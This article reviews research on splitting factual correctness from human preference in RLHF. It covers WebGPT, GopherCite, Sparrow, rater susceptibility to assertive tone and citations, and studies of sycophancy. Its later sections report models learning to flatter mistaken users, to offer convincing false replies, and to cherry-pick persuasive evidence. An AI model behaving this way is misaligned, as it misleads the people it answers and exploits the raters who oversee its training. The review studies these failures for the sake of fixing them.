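# Separating Factual Correctness from Preference in Human Feedback for AI Training

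## What a preference rating measures and why it might be split

A large language model first learns to continue text by training on an enormous collection of it. This makes the model fluent but gives developers little control over which of many possible answers a user gets. So developers add a second stage of training, much of which relies on people, called raters, who read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The two answers and the label for the better one form a preference pair. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns the raters' picks into a training signal.

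A rater may judge an answer better because it is true, because it is short, or because it sounds knowledgeable. Since 2021, researchers have tried to separate these reasons, so that experts, search tools or programs judge whether an answer is accurate, while people's preferences determine style, tone and questions of values. The resulting split reward combines a score for correctness with a separately obtained score for preference.

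### From a comparison to a reward

*Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer and Kumar, 2026) uses "When was Netflix founded?" as an example of a purely objective request and "What should I name my child?" as an example of a purely subjective one. Suppose a model offers two answers to the Netflix question. Answer A is three polished sentences about two entrepreneurs and the decline of the video shop, but it wrongly puts the founding in 1995. Answer B, which is correct, reads "1997, in California."

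A rater sees two responses and records which one they prefer, and often how strongly. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert describes five-point and eight-point scales that run from "A is much better" to "B is much better". The eight-point scale does not allow a tie. Developers then usually discard the strength of the preference and keep only which response was chosen and which was rejected.

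Next comes the reward model, a second neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Developers fit it to a large set of preference pairs using a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores, so the chance that a rater prefers A depends only on how far A's score is above B's. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If 60 out of 100 raters pick A and nothing else constrains the two scores, the best fit puts A ahead by the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.4.

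The last step trains the language model itself, called the policy at this stage. The policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, while a penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from where it started. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), gives the ideal end point of this process. Each answer's starting probability is multiplied by e^(βr), where r is its reward and β sets how strongly rewards affect the result, and the probabilities are then rescaled to sum to one. With β at 5, A's lead of about 0.4 multiplies the odds of A against B by about 7.6. If the model began by giving the two answers equally often, it would now give A, with its wrong date, in about 88% of the cases where it gives either, even though only 60% of raters preferred A.

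The label doesn't record why A won. The 60 raters who preferred A may not have known the date, or they may have known it and decided that the pleasant writing outweighed a two-year error. A's lead of 0.4 can be written as the value of its style minus the penalty for its error. The first explanation could give 0.4 − 0 and the second 1.4 − 1.0, but any other pair of numbers with the same difference would fit the ratings equally well. Asking a thousand more raters to compare the same two answers would give a more exact estimate of the 0.4, but wouldn't show how much comes from style and how much from the error.

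Other preference pairs help somewhat. If some pairs match in style and differ only in the date, the reward model can learn how much raters reward a correct date on average. But that average combines errors raters noticed and forgave with errors they didn't notice. Giving raters the correct date would help only with the errors they missed, while reducing the errors they forgave would require changing what they care about.

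Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternatives shown, and that every answer in a comparison may be wrong. If A, which dates Netflix's founding to 1995, were compared with a third answer that gives 1985, A might well win on accuracy even though both dates are wrong.

Raters may also be answering different questions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes judgments of how good something is of its kind from preferences with everything taken into account. A rater who asks whether A is a good reference answer has more reason to look up the date than one who asks which answer would be nicer to receive. Both raters produce the same kind of label, and as Lambert explains in *Lecture 8*, the reward model combines honesty, tone, format, length and taste into one number.

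### Pooling votes on facts and on tastes

RLHF pools labels from many people, and whether that is sensible depends on what they disagree about. When they disagree about a fact, such as the year Netflix was founded, pooling should treat their judgments as noisy evidence about an answer that is correct whatever they think. This is called epistemic aggregation. Preference aggregation instead combines what people want, such as how long a reply should be, and there is no correct answer apart from their wishes.

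The classic argument for settling a question of fact by majority vote is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* lists its conditions: two options, a majority vote, and voters who are competent (better than a coin toss) and independent of one another. If each rater independently has a 60% chance of picking the right date, a majority vote of 11 raters is right about 75% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is right about 98% of the time.

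Adding raters can also entrench an error. Suppose A's polish misleads people, so that each rater has only a 40% chance of favouring the right date. By the same arithmetic, a majority of 101 raters would be wrong 98% of the time. The raters' independence is also doubtful, since they all read the same confident paragraph. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call the existence of an objectively correct alternative the main metaphysical assumption behind such results. They also argue that competence and independence are in tension, and that the promise of infallible huge crowds comes from unjustified premises. On their account, only the more modest claim that larger groups are more reliable survives. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, draw on this tradition when they suggest that input from diverse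 people should give more accurate feedback about truthfulness. That is plausible for facts that raters know or can look up, but much less so for facts they guess from the prose.

When the question is one of taste, and 60 people in 100 like the three-sentence answer while 40 like the terse one, polling another thousand gives a better estimate of the split but doesn't make the 40 mistaken. With more than two options, there is also no neutral way to pick the winner. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, where three respectable voting rules produce three different winners from the same ballots. For a factual question, we could choose the rule that finds the truth most often, but a question of tone has no correct answer to check the rules against, so choosing a rule is itself a decision about fairness.

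Standard RLHF handles both kinds of disagreement the same way. As Halpern and colleagues describe it, the method treats conflicting labels as noisy readings of one underlying truth, which fits the disagreement about the date but not the one about the tone. Yet under ideal conditions (known preferences for every pair, and a separate, unconstrained score for every answer), Bradley–Terry fitting ranks answers exactly as a voting rule called the Borda count would, by how often each is preferred to a randomly drawn rival. That rule favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate, which is defensible when choosing a house style but odd when deciding which date is correct.

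Researchers who study labelling make the same distinction. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement noise when it comes from inattention or unclear instructions, and signal when the task makes raters draw on their own beliefs and experience. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) pairs noise with a voting rule that tries to recover the one true label, and signal with a "soft" label that keeps the whole distribution of opinion. If the question is when an event happened, a soft label showing that 40% of raters chose 1997 would accurately record their answers but would be a poor way to teach a model the date.

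Answers to some questions can be scored without human preference ratings. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains the policy on the result of a check, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the known one or a program passes its tests. It works only where such a check exists, and Lambert describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer. The Netflix answers are hard to sort this way because the same few words contain a date, which can be checked, and are written in a certain manner, which can't be.

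### The common shape of a split

Designs that try to handle both correctness and preference tend to have four parts, though many have only two or three. A router decides which prompts, answers or individual criteria have a correct answer. A verifier judges those. It may be an expert, a search-based fact checker, a program, or a language model with a reference answer for comparison. A source of preferences, usually raters or a reward model fitted to their choices, judges the rest. A rule then combines the scores, most simply as a weighted sum, or as a gate that withholds reward when the facts are wrong.

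In the Netflix case, the router would send the date to the verifier and the prose to the raters. The verifier would fail A and pass B, the raters would presumably still prefer A's prose, and the combining rule would have to set how much that preference counts. Each of these steps can go wrong, and a routing error may make the later steps irrelevant.

Even questions about dates can be hard to route. If a verifier has 1957 as the year Malaysia became independent, it will mark 1963 wrong. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show how both answers can be acceptable, because the Federation of Malaya gained independence in 1957, and Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia in 1963. Its formal point is that a single score cannot distinguish an answer that lost because it was invalid from one that lost although it was valid under another reading.

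Chua and colleagues also ran a small study in which 20 Malaysians marked answers to 107 mostly value-laden prompts as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were acceptable to a majority of the three. This is weaker support than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw, and independent random judgments at that rate would give the same outcome on about 80% of prompts. The formal point doesn't depend on this result.

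Routers can also make the opposite mistake and treat a personal preference as a fact. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) uses a language model to separate user comments that point out factual errors and logical flaws in answers from personal requests such as "Make it shorter". The instructions for the people who check the model's work list "False Universality" as a typical mistake, in which the model tags one user's preference for bullet points as a correction that everyone would want.

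A verifier can be wrong, or it can check too few claims. If it checks only the year 1997, it will also pass an invented anecdote in the next sentence, and training will then reward the anecdote along with the date. The rule for combining scores can also cause errors. If style counts four times as much as correctness, a modest lead in style is enough to rank A first again, and the policy will still learn to say 1995 even though the verifier judged the date correctly.

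### Whether to split at all

There are two arguments for rating accuracy and preference separately. Accuracy should not be decided by vote, because the votes of people who can't judge it tell us little, and when the same polished writing misleads all of them, adding more voters makes the result less reliable. Experts also have no special authority over matters of taste. A business historian can settle a date in a reply, but is no better placed than anyone else to decide whether the reply should be three sentences long.

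Catching errors and judging writing quality may call for different skills in machines as well. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports that reward models reach 95% accuracy on a standard benchmark that stresses safety violations, factual errors and failures to follow instructions. The paper also tested reward models on 1,800 pairs of texts, in English and Chinese, that had been screened to remove such objective differences, so that the texts in each pair differed only in writing quality. Reward models of the usual kind, which assign a score, did barely better than chance, so high accuracy at catching faults did not indicate an ability to judge prose. Models that write out a judgment did considerably better, though their results varied erratically across genres, so the failure may be partly due to the type of model.

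The argument against splitting the rating is that people judge answers as wholes. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed a public collection in which 1,396 people first said what they valued in an AI's answers and then rated 29,347 answers. "Factual and informative" scored 89 out of 100, near the top of what people said they valued. But length, which the survey hadn't asked about, was the text feature most strongly associated with the ratings. Among answers to the same prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in length went with a rating 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale. People also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative. The study did not check whether the answers were true, and a longer answer may well be more informative, so this doesn't prove that raters were fooled. It does suggest that readers associate accuracy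 with the appearance of thoroughness.

If so, asking the same raters to score accuracy and style separately may record the same overall impression twice. Psychologists have known since the 1920s that an overall impression influences ratings of particular traits, and Chen and colleagues found that models that people rated as strong on one attribute tended to get high ratings on the others. The separate scores are not entirely redundant, though. After the researchers removed this shared impression, people who cared more about a given attribute still favoured the models that others had rated as strong on that attribute in particular.

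How well A is written doesn't affect an outside verifier's check of the date. The preference score is harder to separate from the date. A rater told to judge only the prose may still like A's three sentences less if they believe Netflix was founded in 1997 than if they have no idea.

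## Answers with sources for raters to check, 2021–2022

The earliest attempts to keep accuracy from being lost in a preference rating had raters judge both accuracy and preference, but gave them sources to check. Between December 2021 and September 2022, OpenAI presented WebGPT, and DeepMind presented GopherCite and Sparrow. All three systems looked up web pages, answered from them, and showed the passages they used. Developers have long since replaced the underlying models, but it is still useful to know how the two companies asked raters about evidence and what problems they found.

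*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that did not retrieve sources. A rater comparing the two Netflix answers without sources would have had to know the founding date or look it up. The researchers wanted InstructGPT to be helpful, honest and harmless, and they trained it using a single reward model fitted to rankings by about 40 contractors. When these aims conflicted, they told raters to put helpfulness first when ranking answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

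InstructGPT was still more truthful than GPT-3. It gave true and informative answers about twice as often on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should add nothing to the text supplied, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Raters have the source text in those tasks, which may partly explain why ordinary ratings worked.

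### Judging support instead of truth

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser. The model could search Bing, follow links, scroll, and quote passages, which the software saved as references along with each page's title and domain. It then wrote an answer from the question and its saved quotations. Nearly all the questions came from ELI5, a dataset drawn from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for explanations of about a paragraph.

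Comparing two answers took a rater about ten minutes. The rater first flagged the question if it made no sense or shouldn't be answered, then read the first answer with its references and rated how trustworthy those references were. Next, the rater marked how well supported each claim in the answer was and whether it was relevant. After doing the same for the second answer, the rater compared the two on unsupported information, irrelevant information, the usefulness of supported information, and coherence. Finally, the rater gave an overall verdict on a five-point scale. For this verdict, Nakano and colleagues suggested five priorities in order, with unsupported information first, whether the answer dealt with the core question second, and coherence fourth.

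A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. Raters did not have to verify claims independently, because Nakano and colleagues thought that would be too difficult and subjective. Whether a passage backs a claim is a narrower question, with a procedure that is easier to write down. They expected this approach to make raters agree more often. Raters agreed with one another 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time, but there is no comparable figure for answers without references, so we can't tell how much the references helped.

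*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) introduced GopherCite, a system that passed the user's question to Google Search, read the resulting pages, and returned an answer with one quotation. The software let the model quote only text that appeared word for word in the source, so the model couldn't invent a quotation. Raters then had to judge only whether the answer was "plausible", meaning a reasonable reply if someone asked the question in conversation, and whether it was "supported", meaning that the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true.

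An answer could pass either test and fail the other. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered that they are the only fruit with seeds on the outside, and quoted a page to that effect. Raters marked this as supported but not plausible, since it doesn't explain why. When asked on what day the pubs ran dry in the poem "9-3", GopherCite named a Saturday in March 1977. That answer was plausible but unsupported, because the lines of verse it quoted contain no date.

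GopherCite's raters had to work from what was on the screen, without a search engine, and were asked to assume that Wikipedia is always correct. They were also supposed to mark an answer as unsupported if they knew it was false. The "supported" label therefore mostly measured whether the text on the screen backed the answer, though raters could occasionally catch a false answer from their own knowledge.

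Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, applied the same two questions to dialogue. Their system, Sparrow, could choose whether to search before replying. Raters first said whether the next reply needed an internet search. They then saw four candidate replies, two of which came with a passage from the web. They judged whether each reply was plausible. They also judged whether the passage supported the reply or, for the two replies without a passage, whether facts from the internet could support it. Then they picked the best of the four.

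### From the rater's marks to the reward

Nakano and colleagues trained WebGPT's reward model only on raters' overall verdicts, merging "better" with "much better". Checking each claim could therefore affect training only by informing the rater's verdict. They also tried having the reward model predict some of the raters' other annotations, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy. For most of the project, raters could skip everything except the overall verdict in 90% of comparisons.

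Menick and colleagues gave the check more weight by requiring raters to prefer an answer that was both plausible and supported over one that wasn't. This rule is a gate that raters apply themselves, and it isn't part of the reward formula. For example, "1997, in California" with a suitable quotation beats three polished sentences that give 1995. Fluency and brevity could decide the preference only when both answers passed or both failed. The reward model learned from these preferences and, as a side task, learned to predict whether an answer would pass both tests.

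Sparrow had two reward models. One predicted which reply raters would choose, again with support and plausibility as a side task. This time, Glaese and colleagues found that the side task helped. The other estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken a given rule from a list of 23, which included bans on threats and financial advice. This second model's training data came from separate sessions in which participants tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule and then recorded whether they had succeeded.

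Asking about particular rules also made raters more consistent. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.53 when raters' answers about specific harms were combined into one yes or no, and 0.37 when they judged the same conversations against one general rule about harm.

During reinforcement learning, Glaese and colleagues put the two scores on a common scale and added them. When Sparrow drafted eight replies and had to choose one, they multiplied:

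score = 1 / (1 + e^−(r − m)) × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)^(1/n)

Here r is the reply's preference score, m is the average preference score, and each q is the estimated probability that the reply keeps one of the n rules. If any q is zero, the whole score is zero, but the nth root greatly reduces the penalty for a q that is low but above zero. With 23 rules, a reply that has only a 1% chance of keeping one rule and is certain to keep the others loses about 18% of its score. To match an average reply that keeps every rule, its preference score must be about 0.45 above the average, which corresponds to raters choosing it over the average reply 61% of the time.

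Sparrow's separate scores for rules and preferences also do not fully divide fact from preference. Some rules concern correctness, such as one against claiming to have a physical body, but the accuracy of a reply about history or medicine was left to the preference model. The rule score was nonetheless useful. When Glaese and colleagues trained on preferences alone, raters liked the replies much more, but the replies broke the rules more often. Adding the rule score reduced the violations, and raters still clearly preferred the replies to those of the untrained model.

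### How the answers fared

The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one its reward model scored highest. In 56% of comparisons, counting ties as half, raters preferred these answers to ones that people had written using the same browser. The two sets of answers were about equal in factual accuracy. Raters also preferred WebGPT's answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. For that comparison, Nakano and colleagues removed the references and hired new raters, who got brief instructions and had to check unfamiliar claims with a search engine. Nakano and colleagues put more weight on the first comparison, partly because accuracy is hard to judge without references, even with a search engine.

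Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on two small sets of questions. Raters found its answers both plausible and supported for 80% of 115 fact-seeking questions from the Natural Questions dataset, close to the 84% for the dataset's own answers and evidence. They found the same for 67% of 121 ELI5 questions, which ask for explanations. The ELI5 set was probably easier than ELI5 as a whole, because it included only questions whose top Reddit answer contained a link.

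GopherCite did better when it could decline to answer. Menick and colleagues had the system reply "I don't know" when its answer's reward-model score fell below a minimum. When it attempted only the 70% of questions where its answers scored highest, more than 90% of its answers to the first set and more than 80% of its answers to the second were plausible and supported. So a reward model trained on raters' choices could also help filter out many unsupported answers.

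Raters judged 78% of Sparrow's replies with evidence to be plausible and supported. The figure for the untrained model was 61% when it had to search every time and 70% when it could choose whether to search. Participants who tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule succeeded in 8% of conversations.

The answers raters preferred were not necessarily better supported, however. On GopherCite's ELI5 questions, raters preferred Sparrow's answers to GopherCite's 63% of the time, but they found 54% of Sparrow's answers plausible and supported, compared with 59% of GopherCite's. The last two figures each have a margin of error of more than seven points, so Sparrow may not have been worse on support, but there is no sign that it was better. When Menick and colleagues compared GopherCite with Reddit answers, they noticed that raters often chose an answer for its structure rather than its content.

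### Supported by a source, but false

GopherCite's answers to TruthfulQA questions were often supported by their quotations but false. Menick and colleagues had raters judge the answers twice, once with the quotations under the usual instructions, and once without the quotations but beside a list of known correct and incorrect answers. Raters found 59% of the answers plausible and supported, but only 22% true. Even if every true answer was among the supported ones, 37% of all the answers were supported but false, which is more than 60% of the supported answers.

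When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it said they burn them, and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters' comments suggest that they knew such answers weren't true, but the quotations matched the answers, and the instructions hadn't prepared raters for slogans and fiction.

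Clearer instructions would fix only part of this. Menick and colleagues point out that a system that must quote a source can't support the true answer that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings if no page says so. Their other example is that no US president was ever an AI researcher, which would take a list of every president's occupations to support.

WebGPT did better on the same benchmark, with 75% of its answers true and 54% both true and informative. Its raters could accept common knowledge as support and had to consider whether a source was trustworthy. These rules may have helped, but the two systems differed in too many other ways to tell from the scores. An unreliable page could still lead WebGPT to a false answer. For example, when asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish will bring success, it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

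A quotation can also mislead even when its source is reliable. In all three systems, the model that wrote the answer also chose the evidence for it, and the reward depended on whether the rater was convinced. Nakano and colleagues warned that this encourages a model to cherry-pick references that raters will find persuasive, even if those references don't fairly reflect the evidence as a whole. Drafting 64 answers and keeping the highest-scoring one strengthens this tendency. Menick and colleagues give the example of a study that seems convincing to anyone who doesn't know that several others failed to replicate it.

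Nakano and colleagues thought they saw early signs of the problem in WebGPT's tendency to answer as if a question's assumptions were true. They asked it about conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, wording the questions in sceptical, neutral and affirming ways. The affirming questions, such as "Why did the government fake the moon landing?", tended to produce more inaccurate answers, although with 60 questions in all this was only suggestive. They also worried that citations made WebGPT look more authoritative than it was, and later studies tested how the number of citations affects users.

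Sparrow showed raters a single short passage for each reply, so it could not show them conflicting sources. Glaese and colleagues treated a statement as correct if common sense or a trustworthy source supported each of its factual claims, but they did not study which sources deserved trust. Sparrow often found convincing pages to support medical advice that one of its rules forbade, and training did not reduce violations of that rule.

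To estimate roughly how often Sparrow was right, some of the researchers set its evidence aside and checked its claims against outside sources. They judged around 80% of its answers in 100 ordinary conversations true or mostly true, but added that anyone trying to catch it in an error could easily do so. The rating procedures had not required raters to do this kind of independent research, which later search tools and AI assistants would make easier.

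Nakano et al. and Menick et al. both suggested debate as a remedy, with one model looking for evidence for a claim and another looking for evidence against it. None of the three systems used debate. GopherCite's raters weren't allowed to search and saw only the quotation the model had chosen.

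## What raters miss when they compare answers unaided, 2023 onward

Raters for WebGPT, GopherCite and Sparrow were given passages to check answers against, but raters often see only the answers. In 2023, researchers began measuring how closely ratings made without passages reflect accuracy, and what else makes an answer look accurate.

### How much a factual error lowers a rating

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of raters score answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked whether each answer contained any of ten kinds of error, such as a factual mistake, a distortion of something in the user's request, or a refusal to do something reasonable. The 900 answers were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were reference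 texts from the original datasets.

The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most. Factual errors and distortions of the request lowered it too, but by much less.

This doesn't show whether raters forgave factual errors or missed them, because the error marks came from other crowdworkers who may have missed the same mistakes. Raters also agreed less about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94).

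Hosking and colleagues also included some answers that the same model had written for a different prompt. Raters rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in them, even though the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. Apparently a bad overall impression made raters more likely to see errors.

*Uncovering Factor-Level Preference to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (Kim et al., 2025) used a method called PROFILE to look for the factors behind raters' choices in existing preference data. Kim and colleagues measured 13 properties of each answer with software and GPT-4o. For each property, they took the share of pairs in which raters preferred the answer with more of it, and subtracted the share in which raters preferred the answer with less. A property that always went with the preferred answer would score 1, and one with no relation to raters'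 choices would score 0.

An earlier version of the study, *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (2024), lists the scores. For summaries of Reddit posts, matching the post's intent scored 0.60, matching its formality 0.59, and length 0.26. The share of facts that the post didn't support scored only −0.04. Leaving out ties, this means raters chose the summary with fewer unsupported facts in about 52 of every 100 pairs. For answers to questions on a Reddit forum about academic life, the share of potentially misleading facts scored 0.09, so raters slightly favoured answers with more of them.

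The misinformation score, however, is weak evidence about truth. GPT-4o was told to count medical, legal and financial advice as potentially misleading, and about 30% of the facts it flagged were false alarms. Such labelling mistakes tend to pull scores towards zero, so raters may have cared more about accuracy than the scores show. Oh and colleagues did find a preference for answers without unsupported claims in the WebGPT comparisons, where raters had references and instructions to consider such claims first.

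Some labels are mistakes. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) studied Anthropic's HH dataset, a public collection of crowdworkers' choices between answers for helpfulness or harmlessness. They compared the labels with the scores of eight highly ranked reward models. For 26% of the preference pairs, at most three of the eight agreed with the human label. In one such pair, a user who has settled on board games for a date asks for other ideas, and the answer labelled as better suggests board games again.

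Reward models are trained on human preferences, so disagreement with them doesn't show that a label is factually wrong. Yeh and colleagues therefore had three people relabel 160 of the pairs, with the option to call both answers bad. In 36% of the pairs where most of them chose that option, the reason was that both answers contained misinformation or were irrelevant, yet one answer was still labeled as better in the original data.

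### Assertive answers look more accurate

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues added instructions to the prompts to change how the models wrote. Depending on the setting, the models had to sound cautious and unsure, as if they didn't know the topic, sound authoritative and persuasive, use very simple language, or use very technical language. Crowdworkers then marked errors in the answers without seeing the instructions. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked 300 of the 1,500 answers themselves.

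The table gives the percentage of answers in which each group found an error, leaving out refusals.

| Tone | Factual errors: raters | Factual errors: researchers | Distorted request: raters | Distorted request: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Raters found factual errors about a fifth as often as the researchers did when answers were written with no instruction about tone, and less than a tenth as often when answers were assertive. A developer who relied on the raters would conclude that the assertive answers were the most accurate of the three sets, while the researchers' checks suggest they were the least accurate. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each setting, so the differences among their three figures could be due to chance, but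 the gap between the raters' 2.2% and the researchers' 24.6% for assertive answers is too large to be explained that way.

The cautious answers probably contained fewer errors, since they tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. Yet raters marked more errors in them than in the ordinary answers, so hedging seems to have made raters suspicious. Assertiveness is a confounder here because it changes how accurate an answer looks without making it more accurate. Technical language had no such effect, with raters finding factual errors in 5.1% of the simply worded answers and 4.4% of the technical ones.

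If raters trust assertive answers, training on their ratings could make models more assertive. Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between overall quality scores and assertiveness, though answers may also sound more confident because they are better. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same quality score. They call this preliminary evidence because the models also differed in other ways.

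### Convincing agreement with a mistaken user

A user's opinion can also influence which answer raters prefer. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model seeks approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with a user who is wrong. The problem became widely known in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for causes of sycophancy in 15,000 preference pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH data. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and the researchers used these comparisons to predict the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters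 also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal.

The researchers then collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They compared three kinds of reply: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a convincing reply that agreed with the user. The reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored the convincing wrong reply above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions, partly because the bare correction didn't explain why the user was wrong. The explained correction usually scored higher than the wrong reply, but the wrong reply scored higher 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions, which were those Claude 2 rated most likely to be true.

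Sharma and colleagues also had crowdworkers without internet access compare the explained corrections with the wrong replies, with five people judging each pair. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the misconceptions, so the wrong replies weren't flattering them. The experiment therefore measured whether outsiders could tell a persuasive falsehood from the truth, and provides little evidence of how the mistaken user would have chosen.

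The wrong replies were also unusually persuasive, because the researchers had a model draft 4,096 versions of each and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Ordinary mistakes are probably less persuasive, though training against a reward model may make them more persuasive.

A further test measured how this selection affects truthfulness. A model instructed to be sycophantic drafted 4,096 replies to each misconception, and Claude 2's reward model picked the best. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the winning replies still agreed with the user. A judge that always favoured the truth would have reduced this only to about 25%, apparently because some sets of drafts contained no correction. When Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation, the same reward model picked truthful replies more often. It could therefore partly tell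 true replies from false ones, but its ordinary score gave truth too little weight.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) points out that agreeing with a user is often the right thing to do. Its LLM judge decided whether the user's claim was valid and rated each answer on a seven-point scale from strong disagreement to explicit agreement. The judge's verdicts on whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of test items.

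The researchers applied this method to three datasets: Anthropic's HH data, votes from the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a collection of choices by people in five countries. They took the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. In all three, the most common result was that both answers were equally agreeable.

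Raters often preferred agreement most strongly where it was justified. For valid factual claims, they favored it by more than 14 points in both the HH data and Chatbot Arena. Chatbot Arena raters also favored agreement with invalid moral or interpersonal claims by 23 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favored disagreement. Moral claims are a poor test of whether raters can spot factual errors, but the contrast suggests that the results depend a good deal on who the raters are and what they are asked.

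This weakens the explanation that models flatter people because raters like flattery. But even sensible ratings could teach a model to be sycophantic. If most users in a dataset are right, raters will mostly have good reason to reward agreement, and a reward model may learn to reward it even when the user is wrong.

### Citations that don't support the claim

Nakano and colleagues had worried that citations would give WebGPT's answers more authority than they deserved. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied this on a large scale in *Search Arena*. Over seven weeks in 2025, visitors to a section of Chatbot Arena put their own questions to pairs of anonymous models that could search the web, and cast about 12,000 votes for the answers they preferred.

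The researchers added features of the answers to a Bradley–Terry model of the votes. Answers with more citations did better (coefficient 0.21). If two answers were otherwise evenly matched, one with a one-unit lead in citations on the study's normalised scale would win about 55% of the time. Longer answers also did better, though this effect was less than half as strong for simple factual questions.

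Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to check whether each cited page in about 800 conversations supported the claim attached to it. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so a one-unit lead in either would raise an answer's chance of being preferred from 50% to about 57%. Users seem to have given an answer nearly as much credit for a citation that didn't back its claim as for one that did. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect, perhaps because users didn't notice them or because there were too few to detect an effect.

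These are correlations. An answer with more cited claims is also likely to be longer and to cover more ground, and users may have preferred it for those reasons. To find out whether the citations themselves win votes, researchers would have to show people the same text with different citations.

The votes also weren't meant to judge accuracy. Only 19% of the prompts were simple requests for a fact, and users could have good reasons to prefer an answer that an outsider wouldn't. Excluding ties, three experts who judged 100 of the comparisons agreed with the user 68% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the result shows only that users weren't voting at random.

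### Whether experts with more time would do better

None of these experiments shows how trained specialists would perform with enough time. Hosking and colleagues told the raters who marked errors to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but paid them 60 pence per pair of answers. Median pay came to more than £13 an hour, so a typical rater must have spent less than three minutes checking each pair for seven kinds of error, compared with about ten minutes for WebGPT's raters. Sharma and colleagues barred their raters from looking anything up, to imitate people supervising a model in a field they don't know.

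In the Hosking experiment, the researchers checked answers more carefully than the crowdworkers and found many more errors. But they had also designed the study, knew what they were looking for, and probably worked more slowly, so we can't tell which of these differences mattered. They acknowledged that their marks were not strictly unbiased. They also suggested that trained and well-motivated raters might avoid some of the mistakes, but didn't test this. A proper test would vary time and expertise separately, using answers with known errors. Later experiments with altered long answers met at least the requirement for known errors.

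Asking raters to check for errors before scoring might help even without better raters. The people who marked errors for Hosking and colleagues also gave each answer an overall score, and their scores matched the error marks more closely than did scores from people who hadn't looked for errors. Hosking and colleagues concluded that checking for errors first had made raters take them into account. But the match could also be closer because the same person gave both ratings, and someone who disliked an answer may have marked more errors in it.

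## Separate scores for correctness and style, 2023–2025

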